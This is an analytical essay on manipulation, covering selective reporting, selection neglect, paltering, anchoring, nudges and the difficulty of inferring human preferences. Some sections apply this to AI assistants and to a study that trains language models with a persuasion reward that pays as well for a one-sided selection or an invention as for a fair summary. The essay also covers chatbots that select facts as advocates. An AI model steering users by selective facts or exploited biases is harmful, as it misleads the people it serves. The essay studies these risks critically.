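(The equal starting probabilities cancel out.) An informed buyer knows the seller's rule. Two trials produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 if the drug works and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if it does not, so for her the probability is

0.96 / (0.96 + 0.64) = 0.60

If a working drug is worth £100 to either of them, a useless one is worth nothing and the price is £65, it makes sense to buy only at a probability of 65% or more. The naive buyer buys and the informed one does not. For 1,000 such drugs, the seller's evidence looks like this:

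| Successful trials | Drugs that work | Drugs that do not | Chance of working | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 320 | 80 | 80% | One success |
| One | 160 | 240 | 40% | One success |
| None | 20 | 180 | 10% | Nothing |

Naive buyers buy all 800 drugs with a success to show, of which 480 work, and lose £5 per purchase on average. Informed buyers lose nothing, but they also miss a gain. If they could see both results, they would buy the 400 drugs with two successes and gain £15 on each.

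The definitions agree more about this seller than about the prosecutor. He profits, he hides the second trial, and naive buyers lose money and hold a false belief about how many trials he ran. But if Noggle's account is applied to the buyer's belief about the drug, using the influencer's standard, the seller would manipulate only half of the buyers who see a success, though he shows them all the same thing with the same motive. When only one trial succeeded, his evidence supports 40%, and he moves the buyer from 50% to 67%, away from what he thinks correct. When both succeeded, his evidence supports 80%, so the same record moves the buyer closer to what he thinks correct. Noggle could avoid this split by counting the false belief about the number of trials, which all naive buyers share. A test for reason-tracking also avoids it, because the seller steers buyers towards the drug just as hard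 whether his evidence supports 40% or 80%.

The naive buyer can be a reasonable person. Suppose she knows that some sellers hide a second trial and thinks there is a 10% chance that this one did. Her probability is then just under 66%, and she should still buy. She should decline only if she thinks the chance is above 20%. So a definition that requires the influencer to exploit a cognitive bias can miss this sale, because the seller only needs a reasonable buyer who trusts him slightly too much.

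### Why hiding a failure should not work

In theory, buyers should be able to infer the results a seller withholds, even if no rule requires him to disclose them. Suppose buyers know that he ran two trials and that he can prove the results at no cost. A seller with two successes will show both, because a buyer who is 80% confident in the product will buy and one who is 60% confident will not. A buyer who sees only one success can then infer that the other trial failed, which leaves her 40% confident. If she sees no results, she infers two failures and is 10% confident.

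Economists call this unravelling, and trace it to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. *Verification Required* (2026), which tests language models in games of strategic communication, explains that silence becomes suspicious when evidence is easy to provide and verify. It contrasts this with cheap talk, where messages take no effort to send and nobody can reliably check them. Cheap talk can stop conveying any information as the two sides' interests diverge.

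Unravelling would also protect the judge from concealment even without the law on reporting. Kamenica (2019) points out that the prosecutor's model has the same outcomes as one in which the sender publicly chooses how much to learn and then decides what to reveal in verifiable messages. If the judge knows which tests the prosecutor ran, the prosecutor gains nothing by withholding a result. The drug buyer lacks this protection because she does not know that a second trial exists.

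### People who overlook missing evidence

The theory also assumes that people draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. The amount senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were correct on average.

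The receivers in that game had to guess at the senders' strategy. Enke (2020) removed this difficulty in *What You See Is All There Is* by telling participants the selection rule. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The program then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to make up three. Participants had to answer questions about the rule correctly before they could start.

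In one task, the first number was 150 and the program then displayed 110, 150 and 110. Someone who had guessed "above 100" could infer that the two missing numbers were below 100, and so worth 70 each on average. The best estimate was therefore (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110, while the average of the visible numbers was 130. The median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group that saw a 70 on the screen in place of each missing number.

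Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0 (correcting perfectly for the missing numbers) to 1 (ignoring them entirely). Participants who saw only the selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. Their expected earnings from the estimates were €6.33, compared with €10.32 for the control group. But across three versions of the task, 60% of participants were best described as either correcting fully or not correcting at all, rather than correcting partially.

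That split affects whether selective reporting is profitable for a seller. If every drug buyer had a neglect of 0.5, each would put the probability at about 63% and none would buy. If half of them ignored the missing trial and half allowed for it, average neglect would be the same, but half would buy. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong selection neglect in an investment experiment where people learned from the outcomes of others. The neglect was worse when those others were more sophisticated.

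Enke argues that the missing numbers often do not come to mind. An on-screen hint to pay attention to them cut neglect by about half. Harder arithmetic increased neglect, even when working out what was missing was no harder. Feedback did not reduce it, unlike in Jin and colleagues' game, but the tasks differed enough that the results may not conflict.

These findings suggest that making an influencer explain how he selects facts may not be enough to prevent manipulation. Enke's participants had a full account of how the program selected what they saw, and many still treated what they saw as a fair sample. If the drug seller announced that he only shows successes, some buyers would probably stay at 67%. A line in his leaflet reading "Trial 2: result not shown" might help more, because it would draw their attention to what is missing, as Enke's hint did.

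### Language models as senders

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses Bayesian persuasion to measure how well a model can shift opinions. A sender model argues for a claim, and a receiver model gives its stance on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Across 475 test cases, DeepSeek-R1 moved the receiver by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. The models relied mainly on evidence, credibility and the impact of a claim.

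Cheng and You describe their framework as truthful persuasion that improves welfare. The theory supports that description only if the receiver knows the sender's rule for choosing messages. In their training set-up, the receiver's response depends on the message and on the receiver's own prior, utilities and options, but not on that rule. The receiver is therefore closer to the drug buyer than to the judge. The reward depends only on how far the receiver's stance moves, so it would be the same for a fair summary, a one-sided selection and an invention that moved the stance equally.

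Training on this reward raised a small model's three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38 points against the receiver it trained with, and from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral-7B, which it had not met in training. The sender therefore learned something that works on more than one receiver, though it may be exploiting a weakness that several models share. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved the standard receiver, and Cheng and You accept that such models are not the perfectly rational receivers of the theory. Forty-five people judged whether a receiver's reactions were reasonable, but none of them was the target of the persuasion, so these scores don't measure how far the same selections would move a human reader.

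### Paltering, implicature and attention

The drug seller's conduct has a name. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. A liar by commission uses false statements, and a liar by omission passively leaves out something relevant. In two pilot studies and six experiments, they found that paltering is common in negotiation. (Researchers later questioned data in other work by one of the five authors, Francesca Gino. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of the other four state that she helped to collect data only for the second pilot study, and the fourth does not know.)

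Paltering can be hard to distinguish from omission. If the buyer asks how the trials went and the seller replies "Let me show you a success", he is paltering. If he leaves a leaflet on the counter and she never asks, it is less clear whether he has actively misled her or only failed to mention something. His state of mind may matter too. In Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Rogers describes a palterer as someone who knowingly leads the listener to a false conclusion. A seller who left out the second trial because he thought it was badly run would not fit that description, even though his buyers would be no better informed.

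The philosopher Paul Grice's theory of implicature can explain how a true statement misleads. An implicature is what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of his words, and Grice argued that listeners work it out by assuming that he is cooperating with them. A cooperative speaker gives as much information as the conversation needs, so when the seller presents one successful trial, the buyer infers that there is no other trial worth knowing about. She has reasoned well from the false assumption that he is cooperating. The judge does not assume that the prosecutor is cooperating, so the prosecutor cannot mislead her in this way. The seller could also cancel the implicature by adding that he ran another trial and would rather not discuss it.

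Implicature does not explain every case of misleading with truths. Suppose the seller hands over both results, one success and one failure, then spends an hour talking about the success, including the patients who recovered, the hospital, and the quality of the data. The buyer has read about the failure, and if someone asked her for the odds, she might well work out 40%. But nobody asks, and she is thinking only about the success when she decides.

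Noggle's account covers this seller because it includes attention among the things a manipulator can misdirect. The Bayesian model does not cover the seller, since an ideal Bayesian uses all of her evidence in every choice. The hour of talk therefore has no effect in the model, and a definition built on the model would treat the seller as having disclosed everything. A designer could add a variable for which facts the buyer has in mind, but would then need a standard for how much attention each fact deserves.

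### When every speaker must select

Not all selection is manipulative. A doctor with ten minutes cannot go through forty trials, and a chatbot that answered every question with everything relevant would be useless. Enke notes that newspapers report terrorist attacks but do not run headlines on days without one. A reader who forgets the days without attacks may overestimate the danger, but that alone does not make the editor a manipulator.

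The drug example suggests that the difference lies in how the seller picks the trial. The naive buyer was hurt because the seller chose it for its result. If he instead has room for only one trial and picks it by tossing a coin, a buyer who sees a success is right to be 67% confident that the drug works, even if she never thinks about the other trial. Out of 1,000 drugs, 600 will have a success to show, and 400 of those will work, so buyers gain about £1.70 per purchase instead of losing £5. This is true even though she may read the same record that the original seller would have shown her.

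A coin is a poor guide for most speakers, however. A good adviser chooses facts that matter, and sometimes a fact matters because of its result. A doctor who has seen nine reassuring studies and one that found a fatal side effect should mention that one. She is selecting by result, but she does it to improve the patient's decision. She would have led with the reassuring studies if the alarming one had turned out to be an error, whereas the seller would never lead with a failure.

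Some roles require people to be one-sided, which complicates this. A defence lawyer mentions only what helps her client, but few would say she manipulates the jury, who expect this and will hear from the other side. A company's chatbot may select facts as an advocate would while its users treat it as an adviser. Those users are then in the position of the naive buyer, even if everything it tells them is accurate.

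A developer could test how an assistant selects facts by comparing what users conclude from its selection with what they would conclude from all the facts. This works for a drug with two trials, but for a question such as whether to raise a tax, nobody can list all the relevant facts, and two fair-minded advisers might choose quite different ones. The developer can still run a narrower check by taking a fact that the assistant left out, reversing it so that it supports the assistant's recommendation, and seeing whether the assistant now includes it.

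## Using a cognitive bias to produce a true belief

A seller who shows a buyer one successful trial gives her at least some evidence. An influencer can also change someone's belief without giving any evidence, and the new belief may be true. Suppose a homeowner, like the insurance user, thinks her flood risk is 2% when it is 10%. An assistant asks her whether the risk is above or below 30%. She answers "below", and when it then asks for her own estimate, she says 10%. The assistant has used anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered, even if it is irrelevant. A different assistant brings her to the same estimate by showing her the records for her area and telling her that 10 in 100 houses like hers flood each year.

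In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann lists anchoring among the ways to steer what people believe without giving them reasons. He is interested in benevolent uses, where someone has not responded to good evidence but a well-chosen bias might lead her to the truth.

Both assistants pass a test for false belief, because the homeowner ends up with the correct figure either way. They also pass a test for harm, because both make her more likely to buy the £300 policy, which is worth £500 to her. But the anchoring assistant fails a test for exploited bias, because its question would have had no effect on someone without the bias.

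Unlike the frightened insurance buyer, a homeowner who believes the risk is 10% will refuse to pay more than £500, so she is acting on a good reason, and any fault lies in how she formed her belief about the risk.

Trickery accounts therefore need a position on whether a true belief is faulty when someone holds it for a bad reason. In Noggle's 1996 version, the ideal for a belief is truth, so the anchoring question moved her belief towards the ideal. One could add that a belief should rest on good evidence, and a question about 30% is no evidence that the risk is 10%. But Noggle's test compares the state an influence is meant to leave someone in with her state before it. If her 2% was a guess, she has replaced an unfounded false belief with an unfounded true one, which is hardly a step away from the ideal. If she instead based it on twenty years without a flood, she had some evidence, though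 it was weak, since about one house in eight would go that long without a flood even at a 10% risk. She has then lost a belief with some support and gained an accurate one with none, and the account does not specify whether accuracy or support matters more.

Klenk's carelessness account gives a clearer answer. The anchoring assistant manipulates her if it chose the question for its effectiveness, without regard to whether the question reveals a reason.

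### Ten houses in a hundred

It is less obvious whether "10 houses in 100" exploits a bias as well. Psychologists have studied this kind of wording mostly with a harder problem. Suppose 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and for 9.6% of the women without it. If a woman's result is positive, how likely is she to have cancer? Bayes' rule gives

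(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

or about 7.8%. The same problem is easier with counts. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 test positive. So 103 women have a positive result and 8 of them have cancer, which is again about 7.8%.

Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. Each group is the size it would be if someone went through the women one by one and kept a tally. "80 in 100 women with cancer test positive" is also a count, but it doesn't show how rare cancer is, so the reader has to account for that by multiplying.

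Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that we can't tell whether the mind is capable of Bayesian reasoning without specifying the format in which it receives information. They found that people reasoned better with natural frequencies than with probabilities, without being taught a method. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) reported that 24 experienced physicians, all given the same percentages, estimated the chance of colon cancer after a positive screening test at anywhere from 1% to 99%. The percentages imply an answer of about 5%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that 46% of physicians reached the Bayesian answer when given frequencies, and that the format helped on all four diagnostic tasks.

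Later work confirmed the effect but showed its limits. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, replicated it with 342 college students and found that it mainly helped those who were good with numbers. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs of about twenty years of studies. Most people given natural frequencies still got the answer wrong, but 24% solved such problems, compared with 4% of those given probabilities.

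Researchers disagree about why the format helps. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* describes one hypothesis, that natural frequencies suit minds that learned about risk by encountering cases one at a time. A simpler explanation is that the counts require less arithmetic. If the first hypothesis is right, someone might object that the format takes advantage of a quirk of human psychology, just as an anchor does.

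But if a bias is a systematic departure from a standard such as Bayes' rule, natural frequencies reduce it, because more people reach the right answer by using the evidence. Anchoring leaves the homeowner's original error in place and adds another in the opposite direction, and her estimate is correct only because the two errors cancel out. What counts as a bias depends on how one models the person's reasoning, but on any standard that requires her to follow the flood records, only the counts help her do so.

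However, the mammogram research supports the flood assistant only indirectly, because "10 houses in 100" is another way of writing 10% and the homeowner has no other figure to combine it with. The wording could also introduce a bias. Suppose she pictures ten wrecked houses and becomes willing to pay £800 for insurance, as if the risk were 16%, though she would have paid £500 after reading "10%". The count would then be influencing her partly through fear. A developer could check for this by showing some users the percentage and others the count, then comparing both what they say the risk is and what they are willing to pay.

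### Ninety per cent survival

A harder case is a surgeon who deliberately tells a patient that 90% of patients survive, rather than that 10% die. Both statements are true, and the patient can work out either figure from the other. He may have no false belief about the risk, yet his decision can depend on which statement he hears.

Some defenders of such wording argue that the surgeon cannot avoid it. She has to describe the outcome in terms of survival or death, and if she mentions both, one has to come first. If any wording will push the patient towards one option, it seems odd to accuse her of manipulation for choosing the wording that pushes him towards the better one.

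The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an analogy. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Jones cannot excuse this bump by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Likewise, people will always be subject to some accidental non-rational influence, but that does not by itself justify using such influence on purpose.

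The analogy is imperfect, because Jones could have stood still, while the surgeon has no neutral sentence available. But she can still avoid steering her patients. Suppose 75 out of 100 patients would agree after hearing the survival rate, and 60 after hearing the death rate. The decision depends on the wording for at least 15 of them. If the surgeon chose the wording by coin toss, it would still affect those patients, but she would no longer control which way. She could also tell everyone that of 100 patients, 90 survive and 10 die, which may weaken the effect. Grundmann similarly notes that intentional nudging can be avoided, even though irrelevant influences on a decision may be unavoidable.

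A defender might ask why a coin should decide when the surgeon knows which option is better. If the operation would save lives, leaving the 15 patients to chance seems a strange way to respect them. This is a serious argument for steering them, but someone who accepts it can still call the steering manipulation.

### Nudges as reasons

Both sides of this dispute assume that the survival wording affects patients without giving them a reason. The philosopher Neil Levy rejects that assumption in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019). A nudge, roughly, steers someone by changing how she encounters a choice, without removing options or changing her incentives. Levy argues that nudges typically work by giving people reasons, which they may not consciously recognise. In his view, a mental process counts as reasoning if its function is to respond appropriately to reasons, and quick, automatic processes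 can do that too.

He treats many framing effects as implicit recommendations. When the surgeon chooses to mention survival, the patient may take her to be recommending the operation, and giving weight to a surgeon's recommendation is reasonable. Nobody thinks a patient is irrational just because he would have refused the operation without his surgeon's recommendation.

Levy applies this idea to an experiment with lung specialists. Of those who read a description of a patient, 54% ordered a CT scan. Others read that the scan had already been ordered but not yet done, and 71% of them let it go ahead. The experimenters thought only the clinical facts should matter, so they attributed the difference to bias. Levy answers that another doctor's decision to order a scan is evidence that the patient needs one. Nudges also affect people more when they are tired or distracted, and Levy similarly argues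 that people who are temporarily less able to judge for themselves have good reason to rely more on others' advice.

Levy thinks anchoring can also work this way. The homeowner may suppose that nobody would ask whether the risk was above or below 30% unless it might be near that figure. If so, she has treated the question as a hint, and a test for exploited bias no longer clearly flags the assistant. But the hint is misleading, because the risk is nowhere near 30%. She reaches the truth only because she gives the hint less weight than it seemed to deserve. Levy accepts that nudges can undermine autonomy by presenting bad reasons, much as lies do. So on his account, the assistant may still be at fault even if the homeowner's reasoning is not.

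Grundmann objects that Levy describes some nudges as more intellectual than they are. People often keep a default pension plan because changing it takes effort, even if the default is also evidence of what someone recommends. He also says that other nudges do not involve reasons at all. For example, a message that describes a choice as a loss relies on people giving more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. Grundmann also includes telling people what most of their peers do, but that example is less convincing, because if most of the homeowner's neighbours have flood insurance, they may know something about the river.

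In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas accepts that people sometimes perceive a recommendation in a nudge but questions whether they recognise one. He imagines someone who, whenever she finds a receipt on the ground, assumes that a person dropped it to recommend the shop. She might occasionally be right, but she has not recognised a recommendation, because she would have seen one even if nobody had made it. To recognise recommendations, people must be able to tell, at least to some extent, when someone is making one.

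The evidence Douglas cites is mixed. In one experiment, participants who saw an option presented as the default were more likely to say they had chosen it because the experimenters wanted them to, which supports Levy. In another, experimenters arranged food so that certain items stood out. Only 3 of 91 participants later identified the nudge, and it worked equally well whether or not the experimenters had disclosed their motives. Douglas takes such results as a reason to doubt that people are responding to anyone's intentions. But disclosure would also make no difference if customers already assumed that the shop was recommending the food it made prominent. It would be more informative to tell some customers that the shop had arranged the food at random and see whether the effect disappeared.

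Levy's account is more plausible for the surgeon than for a cafeteria shelf, since a surgeon's patient expects advice. But even for the surgeon, the account does not rule out manipulation. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) argues that people can reason well while being nudged, but that designers can rely on this reasoning to lead them towards the designers' own ends. A surgeon paid per operation could cite the survival rate to every patient, including those who would do better without surgery, and her patients would be sensibly following what sounded like expert advice.

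### If the true risk had been different

The anchoring assistant's question would have worked just as well if the answer it produced had been false. Suppose the homeowner's final estimate is a weighted average, with 5/7 of the weight on her own figure and 2/7 on the anchor:

5/7 × 2% + 2/7 × 30% = 10%

Nothing in this calculation depends on the river.

| True risk | Her estimate after the question about 30% | Her estimate after seeing the records |
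|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 10% | 30% |

If the true risk had been 2%, she would have been right until the assistant asked its question. She would then have been willing to pay £300 for insurance worth £100.

Some philosophers hold that a true belief is knowledge only if the method that produced it could not easily have produced a false one. They call such a belief safe, and a belief that results from a bias seems unsafe. But Grundmann argues that whether a belief is safe depends on what counts as the method. He imagines that Bertrand Russell comes downstairs at exactly 8:15 every morning and reads the time from his grandfather clock. On even days of the month the clock works, but on odd days a demon stops it at 8:15 and restarts it later. Russell always forms a true belief in the same way, yet Grundmann thinks he knows the time only on even days, though he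 admits that not everyone shares this judgement. The difference is in the clock, so the method must include more than what goes on in Russell's head.

An assistant that asks every homeowner about 30% is like the stopped clock. Another assistant could look up the true risk and choose a matching anchor, such as 12.5% for a risk of 5%, 30% for 10%, and 65% for 20%. With the same weights, the homeowner would reach the right answer each time. On Grundmann's account, she might then know her flood risk. The influencer would typically have to know the facts, want her to believe the truth, and steer her systematically and effectively. Grundmann's conclusion assumes that safe belief is enough for knowledge and that the method includes the person who does the nudging. Many philosophers reject the first assumption because they think a knower must also have evidence or exercise some skill.

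Even if Grundmann is right about knowledge, the matched anchors could still be manipulative. He describes nudges that bypass reasoning altogether as manipulative, yet thinks they can produce knowledge. He leaves open whether anyone should use them, and notes that using them misses a chance to make people more resistant to malicious influence.

One could defend the matched anchors by using a different standard of rationality. Andreas Schmidt, whose work Douglas discusses, holds that a way of deciding is rational in an environment if it reliably helps the person achieve her ends there. By that standard, anchoring could be a rational way for the homeowner to estimate risks as long as this assistant asks the questions. Douglas imagines a case that such a standard might also permit. Prisoners in a cold cafeteria drink too little water, so the staff spray a hormone into the air that makes them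 thirsty. The prisoners know about the spray but cannot avoid it. The spray makes their thirst serve their ends better, but using it does not seem to treat them as rational agents.

Like the benevolent insurance assistant, the one with matched anchors passes the reason-tracking test for policies, although the homeowner herself never sees the evidence.

She therefore has no way to defend her estimate against the next person who asks. If a salesman asks her the next day whether the risk is above or below 90%, the same weights move her estimate from 10% to about 33%, and she may pay far too much for insurance. That question may also sway the homeowner who saw that 10 houses in 100 flood each year, but she can look at the records again.

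## One choice read as reasoning or as bias, depending on the human model

It was easy to accuse the anchoring assistant of exploiting a bias, because an estimate of flood risk should follow the flood records. Many choices have no such standard. Suppose a savings app owes a user a £15 bonus, payable in 35 days, but lets her take £10 on day 30 instead. Today she plans to wait for the £15. On day 30 the app sends a notification offering her £10 now or £15 in five days, and she takes the £10. The notification is accurate and puts her under no pressure, and the company saves £5.

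Her choices fit hyperbolic discounting, a common model of how people value delayed rewards. A reward R that is D days away has the value

V = R / (1 + kD)

where k sets how steeply delay reduces value. With k = 0.2 per day, her preference reverses as the £10 gets closer:

| When she compares them | Value of the £10 | Value of the £15 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the £10 is available | 10 / 7 = 1.43 | 15 / 8 = 1.88 | £15 |
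| 5 days before | 10 / 2 = 5 | 15 / 3 = 5 | Neither |
| On the day | 10 | 15 / 2 = 7.5 | £10 |

Under exponential discounting, by contrast, a reward loses the same fraction of its value for each day of delay. If that fraction were 5%, the £15 would be worth about 16% more than the £10 whenever she compared them, and she would always wait. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that only exponential discounting rules out such reversals.

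If her earlier preference is the real one, the app made its offer just when a bias would override that preference, and the offer cost her £5. If her preference on the day is the real one, the app helped her swap something worth 7.5 to her for something worth 10. The timing of the offer doesn't settle which reading is right, since kiosks also put out umbrellas when it rains because that is when people want them. A welfare measure doesn't settle it either, because somebody has to decide which of her valuations to put into it.

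Researchers describe such reversals both as rational and as irrational. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) attributes changing plans to a rational agent whose discount function is inconsistent over time. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists time inconsistency among the ways people may be irrational, and suggests that an AI adviser could usefully correct it. Such an adviser might remind the user of her plan on day 30. If she is rational and now wants the £10, the reminder is an attempt to talk her out of taking it.

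### What each model counts as a mistake

A developer who wants a system to learn people's preferences from their choices needs a human model, because the same choice can reveal a preference or a lapse. The simplest common model is Boltzmann rationality, which treats people as rational apart from random noise. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to

e^(α × utility)

where α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost never errs.

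Suppose the developer uses the values from the table as her utilities and sets α to 1. On the day, the model gives her a 92% chance of taking the £10 and an 8% chance of waiting for the £15. Waiting counts as a mistake in this model because the £10 has the higher utility.

The developer might instead assume that each reward has a fixed utility, whatever the delay. Suppose she takes the £10 in nine of ten choices made on the day but in only one of ten made a month ahead. She has taken each reward ten times, so in the best-fitting Boltzmann model she is indifferent and chooses at random, and the model captures neither her plan nor her temptation.

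Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, warn against treating systematic deviations as noise. They give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values. Their own model gives each outcome a utility, represents the bias as a separate step of hyperbolic discounting, and then adds Boltzmann noise. In this model, the person prefers whichever outcome has the higher utility before discounting. If the utilities are the sums of money, the app's user prefers the £15, and taking the £10 is a mistake that her discounting explains.

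This model can also represent whether people foresee their own reversals. In one of the paper's examples, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. She is "naive" because she did not predict that she would give in. Beth has similar preferences but is "sophisticated", so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Unlike Alice's walk, Beth's detour is evidence that she does not simply prefer doughnuts, because someone who did would have no reason to avoid the shop. Similarly, a sophisticated user of the savings app might ask the company a month ahead not to offer her the £10.

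Evans and colleagues tested whether people draw similar conclusions. In one experiment, 120 participants first saw evidence that the walker liked the cafe best, and they rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation of Alice's route. Other participants, who saw the same kind of walk without any history, more often supposed that the walker had not known about a closer doughnut shop or liked the second shop better. In a third experiment, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. This result is compatible with an even split, given the reported margin of error of 7 points, but it suggests that people don't simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

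Discounting counts as a bias in this model only because Evans and colleagues kept it separate from utility. Another developer could use the same equations, call the discounted values the person's preferences, and predict the same choices. The researchers compared their model with human judgment because they assumed that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in familiar situations, and they made finding another standard a priority for future work.

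A third kind of model treats many apparent biases as sensible uses of limited time and effort. Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman set out this approach, called resource rationality, in 2015. A resource-rational person weighs the benefit of a better decision against the time and effort needed to reach it. Her shortcuts may look like errors in one case but work well across the situations she usually faces.

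Suppose that, in the user's experience, 40% of promised payments never arrive, however long the wait. A month ahead, both sums are only promises, worth £9 and £6 on average, so she plans to wait for the £15. On day 30 she can take the £10 immediately, while the £15 is still a promise worth £9, so she takes the £10. Her preference has reversed although she doesn't discount for delay.

She could read the terms to find out whether this company always pays, then wait for the £15 if it does and take the £10 if it does not. That policy earns 0.6 × £15 + 0.4 × £10 = £13 on average, £3 more than always taking the £10. If she would rather give up £3 than read the terms, she is right not to bother. But if this company does always pay, she loses £5 by following a sensible rule in a case where it fails.

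| Human model | Why she takes the £10 | What counts as a mistake | What the offer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, with discounted values as utilities | It is worth more to her on the day | Waiting for the £15 | Serves a preference |
| Explicit bias | Discounting overrides her preference for £15 | Taking the £10 | Exploits a bias |
| Resource-rational | Her rule usually pays and checking takes effort | Nothing in her reasoning | Exploits a good rule, if the company chose the offer because the rule fails there |

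In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) accept that resource rationality could in theory redefine many biases as the best use of limited computation in some range of environments, but they think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that explaining biases by the environments our ancestors faced wrongly assumes that people roughly want to maximize their reproductive fitness.

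### Why more observation does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a developer cannot choose between these models from the user's behaviour alone, however long the developer watches her. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R specifies how much she values each action in each situation. The planner p is the procedure, including any biases, that turns these values into actions. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if applying p to R produces her policy, meaning her choice in every situation.

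For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes them compatible. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores R and outputs the policy. So even someone who already knew everything the user would ever do could not tell these four descriptions apart:

- She wants as much money as possible, but gives in when a smaller sum is within reach.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and she is perfectly rational.
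- She wants nothing, and her actions have no connection with her wants.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and always picks the action she hates most.

The last three are absurd, and scientists usually dismiss absurd hypotheses by preferring simple ones. But Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and this measure favors the absurd descriptions. Once a program contains her policy, adding "and she values whatever she does" takes only a few more lines. The sensible description has to include how strong each bias is and when it operates, such as why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

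The claim that sensible descriptions are always longer is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. The result also requires a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is a single character. But another part of the argument doesn't need the conjecture. If we reverse both halves of any sensible pair, she wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same, and the description is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

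An adviser that doesn't know a person's reward function could serve that person very badly. Regret here means how much less reward a policy earns than the best available policy. Whatever the adviser does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret.

People often agree in their judgments of each other's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that observation alone cannot supply, namely beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

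The fairly weak assumption that people are at least roughly rational rules out the absurd descriptions, such as one in which the user always does what she hates most. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising method of this kind, which starts by treating people as Boltzmann-rational and departs from this as their behaviour requires. But rough rationality does not decide between her plan to wait and her choice on the day, because she pursues something she values on either reading. Deciding between them takes a more specific assumption, such as that a choice made in advance counts for more than one made when the money is within reach, or that what she later regrets was a mistake.

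Asking her which choice she endorses would give useful evidence, but her answer also needs interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people judged their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. If she says on day 1 that taking the £10 would be foolish, and on day 30 that waiting would be foolish, the developer still has to decide which answer reflects her reasoning and which reflects a bias.

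It may help to look at how a person decides as well as what she chooses, because opposite goals can lead to the same action. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that she will. If Alice were a program, one could check whether she calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided the variables meant what their names suggest. With a person, one would have to know what the signals in her brain stand for.

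This ambiguity affects the same paper's formal definition of manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system "overrides" someone's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret. They hope this will separate manipulative advertisements from informative ones. In the savings example, her regret from the app's offer is £5 if her reward is money, and zero if her reward is what she values on the day. The definition does not determine which reward function she has, because it takes that function as given.

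The definition also gives wrong results even once the reward function is settled. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the definition has no natural default, so a system that fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding her. If her reward is money and she remembers the £10 option by herself, an app that could have talked her into waiting but said nothing counts as having overridden her preferences, which is a false positive. An app that falsely told her the £10 option had expired would have left her with £15 and no regret, so the lie would not count as overriding her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination.

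### Steering people without deciding what is a bias

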